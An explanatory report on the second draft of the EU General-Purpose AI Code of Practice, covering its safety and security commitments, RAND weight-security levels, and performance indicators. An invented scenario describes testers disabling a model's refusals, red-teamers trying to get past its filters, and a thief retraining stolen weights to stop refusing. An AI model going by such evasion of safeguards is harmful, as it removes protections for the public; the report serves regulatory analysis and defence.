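# The second draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: technical risk mitigation, December 2024

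## The AI Act's requirements and the first draft, September to November 2024

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build their products on. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code in three drafts and a final version. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote its part on technical risk mitigation, meaning what a developer does to make a model less harmful and harder to steal.

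### The duties in the Act

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

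Article 55(1), which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes in full, gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

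Technical mitigation rests mainly on two duties in Article 55(1), to mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify which safeguards a given dangerous capability requires, or how much protection is adequate for model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal.

EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are detailed rules written by the European standards bodies. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that legislators chose another route here because only a handful of models reached the threshold, AI safety was a young field, and the duties were to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, much faster than standards bodies work. Article 56 therefore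 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, to serve until standards exist. The first code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties took effect.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The AI Office said in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that providers could choose not to rely on the Code and demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission assesses those means under Article 55(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. A company that does not sign therefore still has all four duties and gives up only a ready-made way of proving that it meets them. Under the first draft's preamble, adherence to the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

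The Act as adopted in 2024 also let the Commission give a code general validity across the Union by approving it through an implementing act. *Article 56*, as amended in 2026, no longer contains that power. It still lets the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, a fallback that put some pressure on the drafting.

### Four working groups and a nine-month timetable

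The AI Office organised the process and appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Working Group 1 covered the rules for all general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, Working Group 2 covered risk identification and assessment, Working Group 3 technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 governance inside the company. Bengio chaired Working Group 3, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. The group had to work with Working Group 2, which was responsible for defining the levels of risk that determine how strong a safeguard needs to be.

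The AI Office sought public input before any of the code was drafted, in a seven-week consultation that closed on 18 September 2024. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital-rights group, published the consultation form with its own answers. Nearly 1,000 people then attended an online kick-off meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By Caroli's figures, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants and model providers 4 percent. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October. Caroli expected the frankest and probably most consequential exchanges to happen in these workshops.

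The September consultation drew 427 responses, according to the chairs in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft gives the number as "nearly 430", and the AI Office's web page on the Code, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives it as "more than 430". These responses informed the first draft, which then drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Those submissions informed the second draft.

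The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, the Plenary (the full body of participants) met on 22 November, and written comments closed at noon on 28 November. Stakeholders had two weeks to respond, and the chairs then had three weeks to review 354 submissions and produce a new text by 19 December. The chairs had written in the first draft that they lacked the time to work out detailed proposals. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they again cited a lack of time, saying the short gap between drafts was why they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

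### Measures 12 to 14 of the first draft

The mitigation text filled three of the first draft's 36 pages. Its obligations were organized into Measures, each with Sub-Measures. The second draft renamed these levels Commitments and Measures. The drafters planned a third level of key performance indicators, but had written none for this part.

Most of the first draft's technical risk mitigation measures depended on a document that each Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) would write for itself. This document, which Measure 7 called the Safety and Security Framework, would set out the provider's policies for assessing and mitigating systemic risk across its models. Under Working Group 2's Sub-Measure 9.3, the provider would sort dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark the level at which risk would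 be intolerable without appropriate safeguards.

Under Measure 12, a Signatory's Framework would map each of those tiers, or each indicator of systemic risk, to proportionate safety and security mitigations. For example, if a provider decided that a model able to find and exploit software flaws without expert help belonged in a high tier for cyber offence, the Framework would have to set out, for that tier, what the provider trains the model to refuse, what safeguards it puts around the model, and how it protects the model from theft. At a minimum, the mapping would have to be designed to keep risk below the intolerable level, and the provider would also have to describe how it would reduce risk further.

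Sub-Measure 12.1 covered safety mitigations, which reduce harm from a model's use. Its examples were changes to the model's behaviour, safeguards around the model once it is part of a system, and countermeasures or safety tools for other actors.

Sub-Measure 12.2 covered security mitigations, which protect unreleased model weights and the related secrets needed to train or use the model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run it. Protection had to begin during development, before the provider had assessed the risks well enough to justify a decision to deploy. For closed models it had to continue after release; for openly released weights it did not apply. The examples here were more concrete:

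- protection of weights in storage, in transit and in use, down to the hardware where appropriate
- access control, monitoring and hardened interfaces
- continuing security red-teaming (mock attacks by hired or in-house testers) and accredited security reviews
- screening for insider threats

Under Sub-Measure 12.3, the provider would state the limits of its mitigations and identify any tier for which none yet existed. Under Sub-Measure 12.4, it would describe how it checks that the mapping remains adequate as circumstances change, for instance when people find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

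All four Sub-Measures open with what Signatories "will detail in their SSF" and introduce the actual mitigations with "could entail", so the obligation was mostly to write a plan. The only firm limit was the intolerable level, which each provider would set for itself, since the drafters were still asking respondents what the tiers should be and whether any consensus on them was forming.

In its mitigation part, the first draft lists open questions only on security, under Sub-Measure 12.2. They concern which cybersecurity and information-security standards should apply to these models at each tier of severity, and how those standards should differ from the ones already used in other fields.

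Measure 13 required a Signatory to produce a Safety and Security Report for every model it developed in the class, at appropriate decision points in the model's development and deployment. This report was the forerunner of the second draft's Model Report. It had to contain the results of risk assessment before and after mitigation, tests of whether the safety and security mitigations worked, and any cost-benefit analysis that the provider used to justify deployment. Sub-Measure 13.6 required enough scientific detail for an independent reader to judge the methods. Sub-Measure 13.7 added a review of the results, internal in ordinary cases and external at higher tiers. Under Sub-Measure 13.8, any report that went to the AI Office had to be the same one that the company used for its own decisions.

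Measure 14 covered the decisions a provider would make based on the report. Under Sub-Measure 14.1, the Framework would list the conditions under which a provider would stop developing or deploying a model, withdraw it from deployment, or delete it. Sub-Measure 14.2 allowed the provider to resume after putting better mitigations in place or "through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". The analysis had to be as rigorous as the tier required. The second route is still odd, because nothing in 14.2 ruled it out for a model above the provider's own intolerable level, which is hard to reconcile with the floor in Measure 12. Sub-Measure 14.3 required the provider to specify when outside bodies, including the AI Office, would advise on such decisions or have to authorise them, but let the provider choose the occasions.

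### What the published submissions asked for

The AI Office promised respondents confidentiality, so the only public submissions are those that organisations released themselves, a small and self-selected share of the 354. Five of them come from a trade association, a professional society, two advocacy groups and an AI-sharing platform. None of the five provided a model above the compute threshold, and the providers' workshops with the chairs were not public. According to the Commission's brief account of the November working-group meetings, participants gave oral feedback, questioned the chairs and answered interactive polls, and the Plenary then heard a summary. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, adds that existing ISO standards came up repeatedly in Working Group 3's session.

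Existing security standards also came up in written responses. ACT | The App Association's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a survey response from a trade group for app developers, left the boxes on Measure 12 empty but proposed ISO 27001, the general international standard for managing information security, in answer to a broader question about security. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from the European policy committee of a large professional society for computing, listed existing resources such as MITRE's framework of attack techniques and the machine-learning security principles of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It also called for the European standards bodies to write new standards to support the Act. Neither response matched a standard to a tier of severity, which was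 the harder half of the drafters' question. ALLAI objected that ISO standards could not deal with risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which is a fair point about mitigation in general but has little bearing on the theft of weights.

CDT Europe, a Brussels group that campaigns for human rights in technology policy, found Sub-Measure 12.2 unclear on whether developers of open models must protect weights that they intend to release, even when they build the model in public from the start. It thought such a requirement would burden these developers heavily for little benefit and asked the drafters to clarify. There is a case for protecting weights before release, since a provider that has not finished assessing a model does not yet know whether releasing it is safe. This does not resolve the question for projects whose weights are public throughout training.

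Most complaints about safety mitigations concerned the risks that providers would have to mitigate. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of the AI-sharing platform's comments, criticised the draft's list of systemic risks as too speculative. The company worried that developers would each work in isolation on mitigations of uncertain value for remote hazards. It preferred that independent researchers study risks and mitigations together, with developers supplying information and applying the findings, partly because small firms cannot afford to do such work alone. CDT Europe shared the doubts about the list and also feared over-censorship. It wanted providers to favour mitigations based on users' behaviour over content filters. ALLAI wanted societal measures alongside the technical ones and equal rigour from small companies, whereas the app developers asked for less paperwork, especially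 for small firms.

The app developers made the bluntest objections to Measure 13. They wanted 13.6 deleted because they considered the scientific detail too burdensome, and 13.8 deleted because they thought no company should have to give internal decision-making material to an enforcement authority. They also asked to keep trade secrets out of the reports. The Act already requires the authorities to keep information confidential, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets but not the objection to 13.8, which is about the regulator's own use of the material. Without 13.8, however, the AI Office could not be sure that the report it reads is the one the company based its decision on.

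The app developers also asked the drafters to remove Measure 14, arguing that nobody can list in advance every reason for not proceeding and that the Act gives the AI Office no part in a company's decisions. Their second argument fits a wider criticism. The law firm Freshfields observed in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the draft introduced obligations not found in the Act. Sub-Measure 14.3 is a weak example, however, because it did not require anyone to seek the AI Office's permission. ALLAI did not comment on Measure 14, but in its remarks on the draft's general principles it asked for a far stricter rule that would oblige providers to decide against further development or deployment when their system poses a systemic risk. Taken literally, that would come close to banning the whole class of models that Article 55 regulates.

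The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee asked for Measure 14 to say "release" instead of "deployment", because the Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system, while Measure 14 concerned the provider's decision to make a model available. In its reply to the second draft, the committee said that eight of its twelve recommendations on the first draft had been taken up.

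## How the second draft rewrote the mitigation measures

The second draft turned much of the first draft's duty to write plans into a duty to carry them out. It also renamed Sub-Measures as Measures, so "Measure 13" in the November 2024 draft is a top-level obligation, while "Measure 13.1" in the December draft is a second-level one. The European Commission said in its announcement that the chairs had tried to show more clearly which duties came from the AI Act itself.

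The chairs split the old Measure 12 into Commitment 11 on safety and Commitment 12 on security. They moved its central requirement, to map risk tiers to mitigations, into Commitment 4 on the Safety and Security Framework.

| First draft | Second draft | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 12 (mapping) and 12.3 (limits of mitigations) | Commitment 4, mainly Measures 4.2 and 4.3 | Tiers for each risk, plus a margin of safety |
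| Sub-Measure 12.1 (safety) | Commitment 11 | Duty to implement; six suggested mitigations |
| Sub-Measure 12.2 (security) | Commitment 12 | One minimum level for every Signatory |
| Measure 13 (reports) | Commitment 5 | No duty to share the internal report itself |
| Measure 14 (decisions) | Commitment 13 | Staged release added; cost-benefit route gone |

### Risk tiers and their mitigations

Some respondents had found the scope and structure of the Framework unclear, so the chairs brought together requirements from several Measures of the first draft under Commitment 4. They said they expected to clarify more in the next draft. A Signatory now had to adopt the Framework, implement it and make it available to the AI Office.

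Under Measure 4.2, the provider would define tiers for each systemic risk it identified, whereas the first draft had applied tiers to capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk. Providers could still define a tier by what a model can do, but also by harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or a mix of these. "Where possible", the tiers would follow a scale comparable across Signatories. Each risk needed at least one tier marked "unacceptable", which replaced the first draft's "intolerable". The provider still set the threshold for that tier and had to justify it, but the AI Office could now influence it later, because the provider had to follow any guidance the Office gave on what level of risk is unacceptable.

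Measure 4.3 required the provider to describe and justify the mitigations for each risk tier. These could either take effect once a model reached the tier or keep it from getting there. For an unacceptable tier, the provider also had to explain why it expected the mitigations to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, "accounting for a margin of safety". It had to describe the conditions under which the mitigations were likely to fail and, where appropriate, state that no mitigations yet existed.

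Under Measure 10.10, in Working Group 2's part of the draft, the margin had to account for the possibility that evaluators fail to draw out everything a model can do, for improvements people may find after release, and for general uncertainty in the evidence. It had to be "considerable", but the draft gave no figure or method for calculating it.

Measure 4.4 asked providers to forecast when they expected to develop a model that would reach each tier their existing models had not. They would state the uncertainty in each forecast and name intermediate signs to watch for. The first draft had asked for similar forecasts, tied to indicators of risk.

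### The Model Report

Commitment 5 renamed the Safety and Security Report the Safety and Security Model Report, to make clear that it covered a single model. The first draft had required a report on every model with systemic risk that a Signatory developed, but the second required one only for those placed on the EU market.

The report would compare the model's risk with and without mitigations. Under Measure 5.3, it would also set out "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the safety and security claims the provider used to justify deployment, and state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. For example, a company that argued its model was safe to release because a filter blocked dangerous requests would have to present the filter's test results, explain why they supported the claim, and say what would undermine it, such as a new technique for getting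 past the filter. The draft's example of a sufficient justification was a demonstration that mitigations brought the risk below the unacceptable tier.

Measure 5.3 also replaced the old Sub-Measure 13.8, which required companies to send the AI Office the same reports they used internally. The chairs said they dropped it because respondents found it onerous and because it could harm internal decision-making. For example, they said, a legal department might require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks, because anything staff wrote could reach the regulator. This concern is serious, because the rule would defeat its purpose if it discouraged companies from looking for dangers. However, the replacement is easier to satisfy without following its intent, because a company could write the chain of reasoning after making its decision.

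### Commitment 11: safety mitigations

Under Commitment 11, Signatories committed to implementing safety mitigations that were proportional to the risk, state-of-the-art and sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The drafters did not require any particular mitigation. Measure 11.1 in the European Commission's second draft listed six that Signatories were "encouraged to consider":

- filtering and cleaning the training data
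- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
- changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests
- restricting deployment, for instance to vetted users
- giving other actors countermeasures or safety tools
- "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" on the model's behaviour

The first five are recognisable engineering or release practices. The sixth, a numerical assurance about how a model will behave, was still a research goal for large general-purpose models.

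Measure 11.2 defined state-of-the-art mitigations as those that "best reflect the relevant findings of research, technology, and experience" and use the best-known procedures for mitigating systemic risk. These mitigations did not have to reduce every risk as far as possible. Providers were to prioritise the highest-tier risks, and the drafters encouraged them to weigh any benefits that would be lost through a mitigation.

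Some respondents had asked for more detail on which safety mitigations were required. The chairs answered that the field had "few established solutions that are known to work" and that a fixed list could become outdated or even counterproductive. They preferred an outcome-based approach, in which the provider commits to an acceptable level of risk and chooses how to reach it.

The list therefore only partly meets the request, because it names kinds of mitigation without specifying which ones each tier needs or how well they must work. For example, a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% both count as "monitoring and filtering". The duty to reach acceptable levels is stronger, but the provider defines what is acceptable, subject to any guidance from the AI Office.

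*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), from the same month, surveyed 76 experts on 27 mitigations. They considered a broad range of them effective and technically feasible. The three that stood out were sharing information on safety incidents and security, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. Measure 11.1 lists none of these three. They are ways of finding and reporting problems, which the Code covers in other Commitments. The survey also measured expert opinion rather than performance in use, so its findings are compatible with the chairs' claim that few technical fixes were known to work.

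### Commitment 12: security mitigations

The second draft was much more specific about security. Commitment 12 required signatories to protect unreleased model weights and "associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights" against highly motivated and well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, in line with a benchmark called RAND SL3.

The benchmark comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, staff bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. It then generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest level where the attackers could plausibly use the method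 it guards against.

| Level | Attackers that the system can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
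| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Measures 12.1 to 12.5 list the controls that a Signatory would at least have to adopt:

- **12.1, general practice:** strong passwords, email filtering, prompt software updates and protection against physical intrusion, in line with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which the app developers had suggested.
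- **12.2, assurance:** frequent reviews by an accredited third party, frequent red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a team that monitors alerts and responds to breaches.
- **12.3, stored weights:** a register of every device that holds weights, dedicated storage, encryption in storage and transport, and restricted access to data centres.
- **12.4, access:** explicit authorisation of every person and program with access, security reviews of software that touches the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave.
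- **12.5, insiders:** background checks on people who could obtain the weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats.

Measure 12.6 set the period of protection, from before training until the provider securely deletes the weights or releases them openly. This answers part of CDT Europe's question about open models, because a developer that intends to release its weights must protect them until it does. The rule has little effect on weights that are public throughout training, since it covers only unreleased ones.

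A Signatory could adopt every listed control and still fall short of SL3 as RAND describes it. Under SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights freely. They must work on an isolated network or through software that makes copying difficult, for example by limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. No more than 20 people may be able to make copies. The organisation also needs two independent layers of defence, each able to hold if the other fails completely. The draft called for reducing "the number of people who have non-hardened direct access" but set no maximum. In one respect it went further than SL3, by including confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. RAND placed this at SL4 and thought it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. The draft required it only "once available and practical".

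The draft said explicitly that its list of controls was not exhaustive, so any further requirements had to come from the reference to SL3 in the opening of Commitment 12. RAND's benchmarks are awkward to use this way, because RAND had written that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime and should inform security teams' decisions, not supersede them.

RAND's levels also covered only weights, which are very large files that few people need to read directly, whereas an engineer can remember a model's design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate five-level scale for protecting such knowledge, identified 44 ways to steal it, and made dividing it among staff the central principle. No such scale existed in December 2024, so SL3 gave Signatories little guidance on protecting their algorithmic insights.

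The larger change was in how much security a model needed. The first draft required security mitigations to be proportional to a model's risk indicators or tiers. In the second draft, Commitment 12 set the same minimum security level for every Signatory, whatever tiers its models had reached, and encouraged SL4 or above for providers that expected "state-level adversaries" to attempt theft. The chairs said respondents had asked for more concrete mitigations. They said they believed this level was appropriate and anticipated feedback on it.

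A single minimum security level is reasonable because a provider does not know a model's tier until it has tested the model, and the weights can be stolen before then. It is also easier for the AI Office to check than a level that depends on each company's own tiers. But the minimum, SL3, is likely to be too high for some models and too low for others. A company whose model only just crosses the compute threshold would have to meet it even if the model can do nothing that openly released models cannot. The same level would apply to the most capable model in the world, whose weights intelligence services would most want, and the draft only encouraged its developer to protect them against states.

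### Commitment 13: stopping, resuming and releasing in stages

Commitment 13 covered cases where the mitigations were not good enough. Under Measure 13.1, the Framework would list the conditions under which a provider would not proceed with development and deployment, because it could not keep risk below the unacceptable level or had not appropriately mitigated a lower risk. The provider would also describe how it would withdraw a model that was not openly released and fall back on another. The second draft dropped the first draft's mention of deleting a model.

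Under Measure 13.2, a provider that had decided to stop could resume only after putting appropriate mitigations in place and then carrying out any risk assessments needed to show that risk was below the unacceptable level. The first draft had also allowed providers to resume on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis and had required them to include one in the report. The second draft removed both provisions, which closed a loophole for models above the provider's own intolerable level. The chairs did not mention this among their two major changes to the Commitment. Measure 5.3 encouraged providers to consider benefits when justifying deployment, but benefits could no longer replace a demonstration that the risk was acceptable.

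Under the new Measure 13.3, a provider would state "whether and how" it would release models in stages, for example by starting with vetted users, widening access as risk assessments allowed, or making a closed release before any open one. This wording allowed a provider to state that it would not stage its releases.

Measure 13.4 replaced the old provision on outside input and authorisation. The provider had to disclose if and when external actors, including governments, would have input into its decisions, but the drafters added that this did not require anyone's involvement or authorisation. They cited the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders in assessing risks and judging their safety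 frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Commitment 13 added little in principle for these companies, though signing the Code would tie the promise to their duties under the AI Act.

### An invented case: a model with dangerous hacking skills

Suppose a company is training a model for release in the EU. Cyber offence is one of five risks that every Signatory must treat as systemic, so the company's Framework has tiers for it. The company tests its models on 100 unpublished hacking tasks of the kind specialists perform against critical infrastructure, and treats the risk as unacceptable without safeguards once a model can solve 50. It sets a safety margin of 15 tasks, so the mitigations for that tier apply once a model can solve 35.

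The Framework must be ready and the security controls in place before the final training run. During training, the company tests the model at set milestones, which the draft suggests could come at every two- to fourfold increase in effective computing power. At one milestone the model solves 38 tasks, which is below the line but inside the margin, so the company begins preparing safeguards. After further training, testers who have switched off the model's refusals get it to solve 56 tasks.

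The model has now reached the unacceptable tier, and the company's conditions for not proceeding apply unless its mitigations are sufficient. The company holds back the release and refers the decision to its management, as its Framework provides. Whether training may continue now depends mostly on security, since outsiders can only get access to the model by stealing it.

The company trains the model to refuse requests for working attacks, adds a filter to detect them, and restricts the most sensitive functions to vetted security firms. Testers then spend several weeks trying to get past these safeguards and complete only four of the 100 tasks. On this evidence, the company argues that the risk to the public is acceptable. Because the model can do things that no model on the EU market can, Measure 16.1 also requires qualified outside assessors to carry out relevant parts of the risk assessment.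 If the company searches in good faith and finds no such assessors, it may rely on its own staff and explain why. It may also disagree with the assessors if it records this in the Model Report.

Theft is harder to deal with because the filter and the vetting stay on the company's servers, and a thief with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The thief then has the model that solved 56 tasks. Commitment 12 requires protection only at SL3, which RAND does not expect to stop an intelligence service. Measure 4.3 may require more, because the company has to justify its expectation that the mitigations *as a whole* reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and it would struggle to do that while ignoring the most likely thieves. A cautious company would conclude that this tier needs SL4, but the draft leaves that decision to the company.

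If the company is satisfied on both counts, it can release the model in stages, starting with the vetted firms. It does not need the AI Office's approval, but it must send the Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and the second draft encourages it to do so two weeks earlier. Releasing the weights openly would be much harder to justify, since anyone could then remove the refusals and the company could not withdraw the model.

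If the safeguards fail instead, and testers still complete 40 tasks, the company cannot resume by arguing that the model's benefits outweigh the danger. It has to improve the safeguards or keep the model off the market. It cannot avoid this requirement by using the model only internally, because the draft counts internal use as deployment. But the AI Office might never receive a report on a model used only internally. Measure 6.3 calls for documentation in a Model Report before internal deployment too, but Commitment 5 requires a report only for models placed on the EU market, and Measure 19.4 sets no deadline for sending one before a model is placed on that market.

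## Performance indicators and allowances for small providers

The second draft introduced key performance indicators (KPIs), which are numbers or checks meant to show whether a provider is meeting a Measure. None of the KPIs set a target for how well a safeguard had to work. In the hacking example, testers completed 56 of the 100 tasks without safeguards and 4 with them. Figures like these would let a regulator compare different companies' safeguards.

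### What the KPIs were for

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to aim to ensure that codes include KPIs "as appropriate" and that Signatories report regularly on their actions and results, measured against the KPIs.

The chairs planned to draft Measures and KPIs precise enough that a provider would know how to comply, and to make them stricter for higher risks, for instance by attaching several KPIs to a single Measure. They also wanted both to be hard to game, so they planned to avoid unnecessary proxies, which are easy to count but only stand in for what matters.

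The chairs called the KPIs in the European Commission's second draft "preliminary" and asked for feedback on them. They labelled every list of KPIs "Potential" in the chapters on systemic risk, but did not use that word in the copyright chapter. They also wrote that any gaps came from a lack of time and were not final decisions. So the number of KPIs under a Commitment is weak evidence of how much the drafters cared about it.

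### Where the drafters put them

The second draft contains 65 KPIs. Sixteen concern copyright, and the other 49 apply to providers of models with systemic risk.

| Commitment | Subject | KPIs | With a target figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and Security Framework | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Model Reports | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Risk management over a model's lifetime | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Evidence collection | 16 | 16 |
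| 12 | Security mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | Responsibility within the company | 3 | 0 |
| 15 | Checks on the Framework | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | External assessment | 6 | 0 |
| 18 | Whistleblowing | 6 | 0 |
| 21 | Public transparency | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 7–9, 11, 13, 17, 19, 20 | Other subjects, including safety mitigations and deployment decisions | 0 | 0 |

Most of the KPIs under Commitments 14 to 21 measure whether a role, policy or document exists. A few set deadlines, such as giving outside assessors access to a deployed model within 30 days of a request.

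Working Group 3's own chapter, Commitments 11 to 13, has only two KPIs, both on security. One of them, KPI 12.6.1, appears again under a Measure about how much security detail to publish. Its text is unrelated to publication, so the repeat looks like a copying mistake, and the table counts it once.

Evidence collection, Working Group 2's subject, has 16 performance indicators. Testing produces things that are easy to count, such as evaluations and working hours, which may partly explain why it has more indicators than technical risk mitigation. But the chairs had defended Commitment 11 as outcome-based, and an outcome-based approach needs some measure of outcomes. They could have proposed a measure without setting a target, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards.

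KPI 5.2.1 comes closest. It is the percentage of identified risks for which the Model Report compares the model's risk with and without mitigations, and its target is 100%. The company in the hacking example would satisfy it for cyber offence by reporting its scores of 56 and 4, but would also satisfy it if the scores were 56 and 40.

### KPIs that measure coverage

Several KPIs measure what share of required items a provider has covered. KPI 4.2.1 is the percentage of identified risks that have an unacceptable tier and an explanation of how the provider chose it. KPI 4.3.1 is the percentage of risk tiers for which the Framework either describes mitigations or states that none exist yet. Both have a target of 100%.

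Suppose a company identifies five systemic risks and defines three tiers for each, making 15 tiers. It describes mitigations for 12 of them. For the other three, the top tiers of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human oversight, it states only that no adequate mitigation exists. The company scores 100% on KPI 4.3.1 because the KPI counts these statements as well as described mitigations. If only described mitigations counted, it would score 80%.

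Giving credit for the three admissions is reasonable because a company that lost points for them would be tempted to list mitigations it does not believe in. An honest statement that nothing works yet is also a reason not to proceed under Commitment 13. But the score alone does not show that the company has no answer to three of its worst cases. Reporting the 12 and the three separately would have made this clear.

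The two security KPIs also have targets of 100%. KPI 12.4.1 covers the interfaces and access points to unreleased weights, and KPI 12.6.1 covers copies of the weights. Full coverage is the right aim because a thief needs only one unprotected copy. However, a company can count only the copies it knows about. If it has protected all 40 copies in its register, but an engineer has left an unprotected copy on a test server, it will report 100%, although the true figure is about 98% (40 of 41) and the uncounted copy is the one most at risk.

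KPI 12.6.1 is also awkward to calculate. It measures the percentage of copies that have the mitigations in Measures 12.1 to 12.5, but some of those mitigations, such as email filtering and background checks, protect the whole company rather than a particular copy.

### KPIs that measure effort and quality

KPI 10.4.1 measures effort on elicitation, the drawing out of a model's full abilities in testing, for instance by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or switching off its refusals. With too little elicitation, a company may place its model in too low a risk tier and give it too few safeguards. The KPI compares the engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest risk tiers with "the largest internal non-safety project", and sets a target of 75%. The drafters did not specify which of that project's hours to use.

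Suppose the company's largest such project is a coding assistant that took 40,000 engineering hours, including 4,000 on elicitation. The company spends 3,200 hours on elicitation for its highest-tier evaluations. That is 8% of the project's total hours, and the company would need 30,000 hours to meet a target based on that total. It passes if the target is based on the project's elicitation hours alone, since 3,200 is 80% of those.

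The drafters probably meant the comparison with elicitation hours, since under Measure 10.4 providers should roughly match "the elicitation efforts spent on their leading non-safety research projects". But the KPI is an *average* percentage. If the 3,200 hours cover four evaluations and the company averages across them, the average is 800 hours, or 20%, and the company fails.

Hours are a rough proxy, because a team that automates its elicitation would score lower than one that does the same work by hand.

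KPI 10.2.1 sets a target for 80% of the evaluations a Model Report uses for the highest risk tier to be state-of-the-art. Measure 10.2 defines state-of-the-art evaluations as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, what it tends to do or what effects it has. The draft provides no way of asking those researchers, so the provider would usually have to judge for itself whether an evaluation qualifies.

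A percentage target can also reward companies for leaving out evidence. If eight of a company's ten evaluations are state-of-the-art, it meets the target exactly. If it then adds an older test that found something worrying, its share falls to 73% (8 of 11) and it misses the target. A company with only one evaluation scores 100% if that evaluation is state-of-the-art.

KPI 10.12.3 has a different problem, because it depends on what other companies do. Half of a provider's licensees should report "actionable evidence" about the highest-tier risks. If the model causes no problems, the licensees may have nothing to report, and the provider would then miss the target.

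### Separate targets for small and open-source providers

Article 56 requires KPIs and reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. Under the same article, measures for assessing and managing systemic risk should be proportionate to the risks. The chairs similarly write in their drafting principles that Measures and KPIs for general-purpose models should take account of a provider's size, but for models with systemic risk they specifically mention only KPIs.

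The European Commission's first draft already contained this principle but had no KPIs to apply it to. It exempted small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) from two copyright Sub-Measures. Its section on systemic risk included a commitment to simpler compliance "where appropriate" and a question for respondents about whether risk-management roles should depend on a provider's size.

The second draft set separate targets for SMEs in four KPIs, all under Commitment 10:

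| KPI | What it counts | Larger providers | SMEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3.3 | Evaluations that other researchers can readily run themselves | 25% | 0% |
| 10.7.1 | Research hours that staff spend on exploratory safety research | 10% | 0% |
| 10.8.1 | Parties with whom the provider has shared guidance on good practice | 10 | 0 |
| 10.8.2 | New evaluation tools shared with at least five other providers or evaluators | 3 | 0 |

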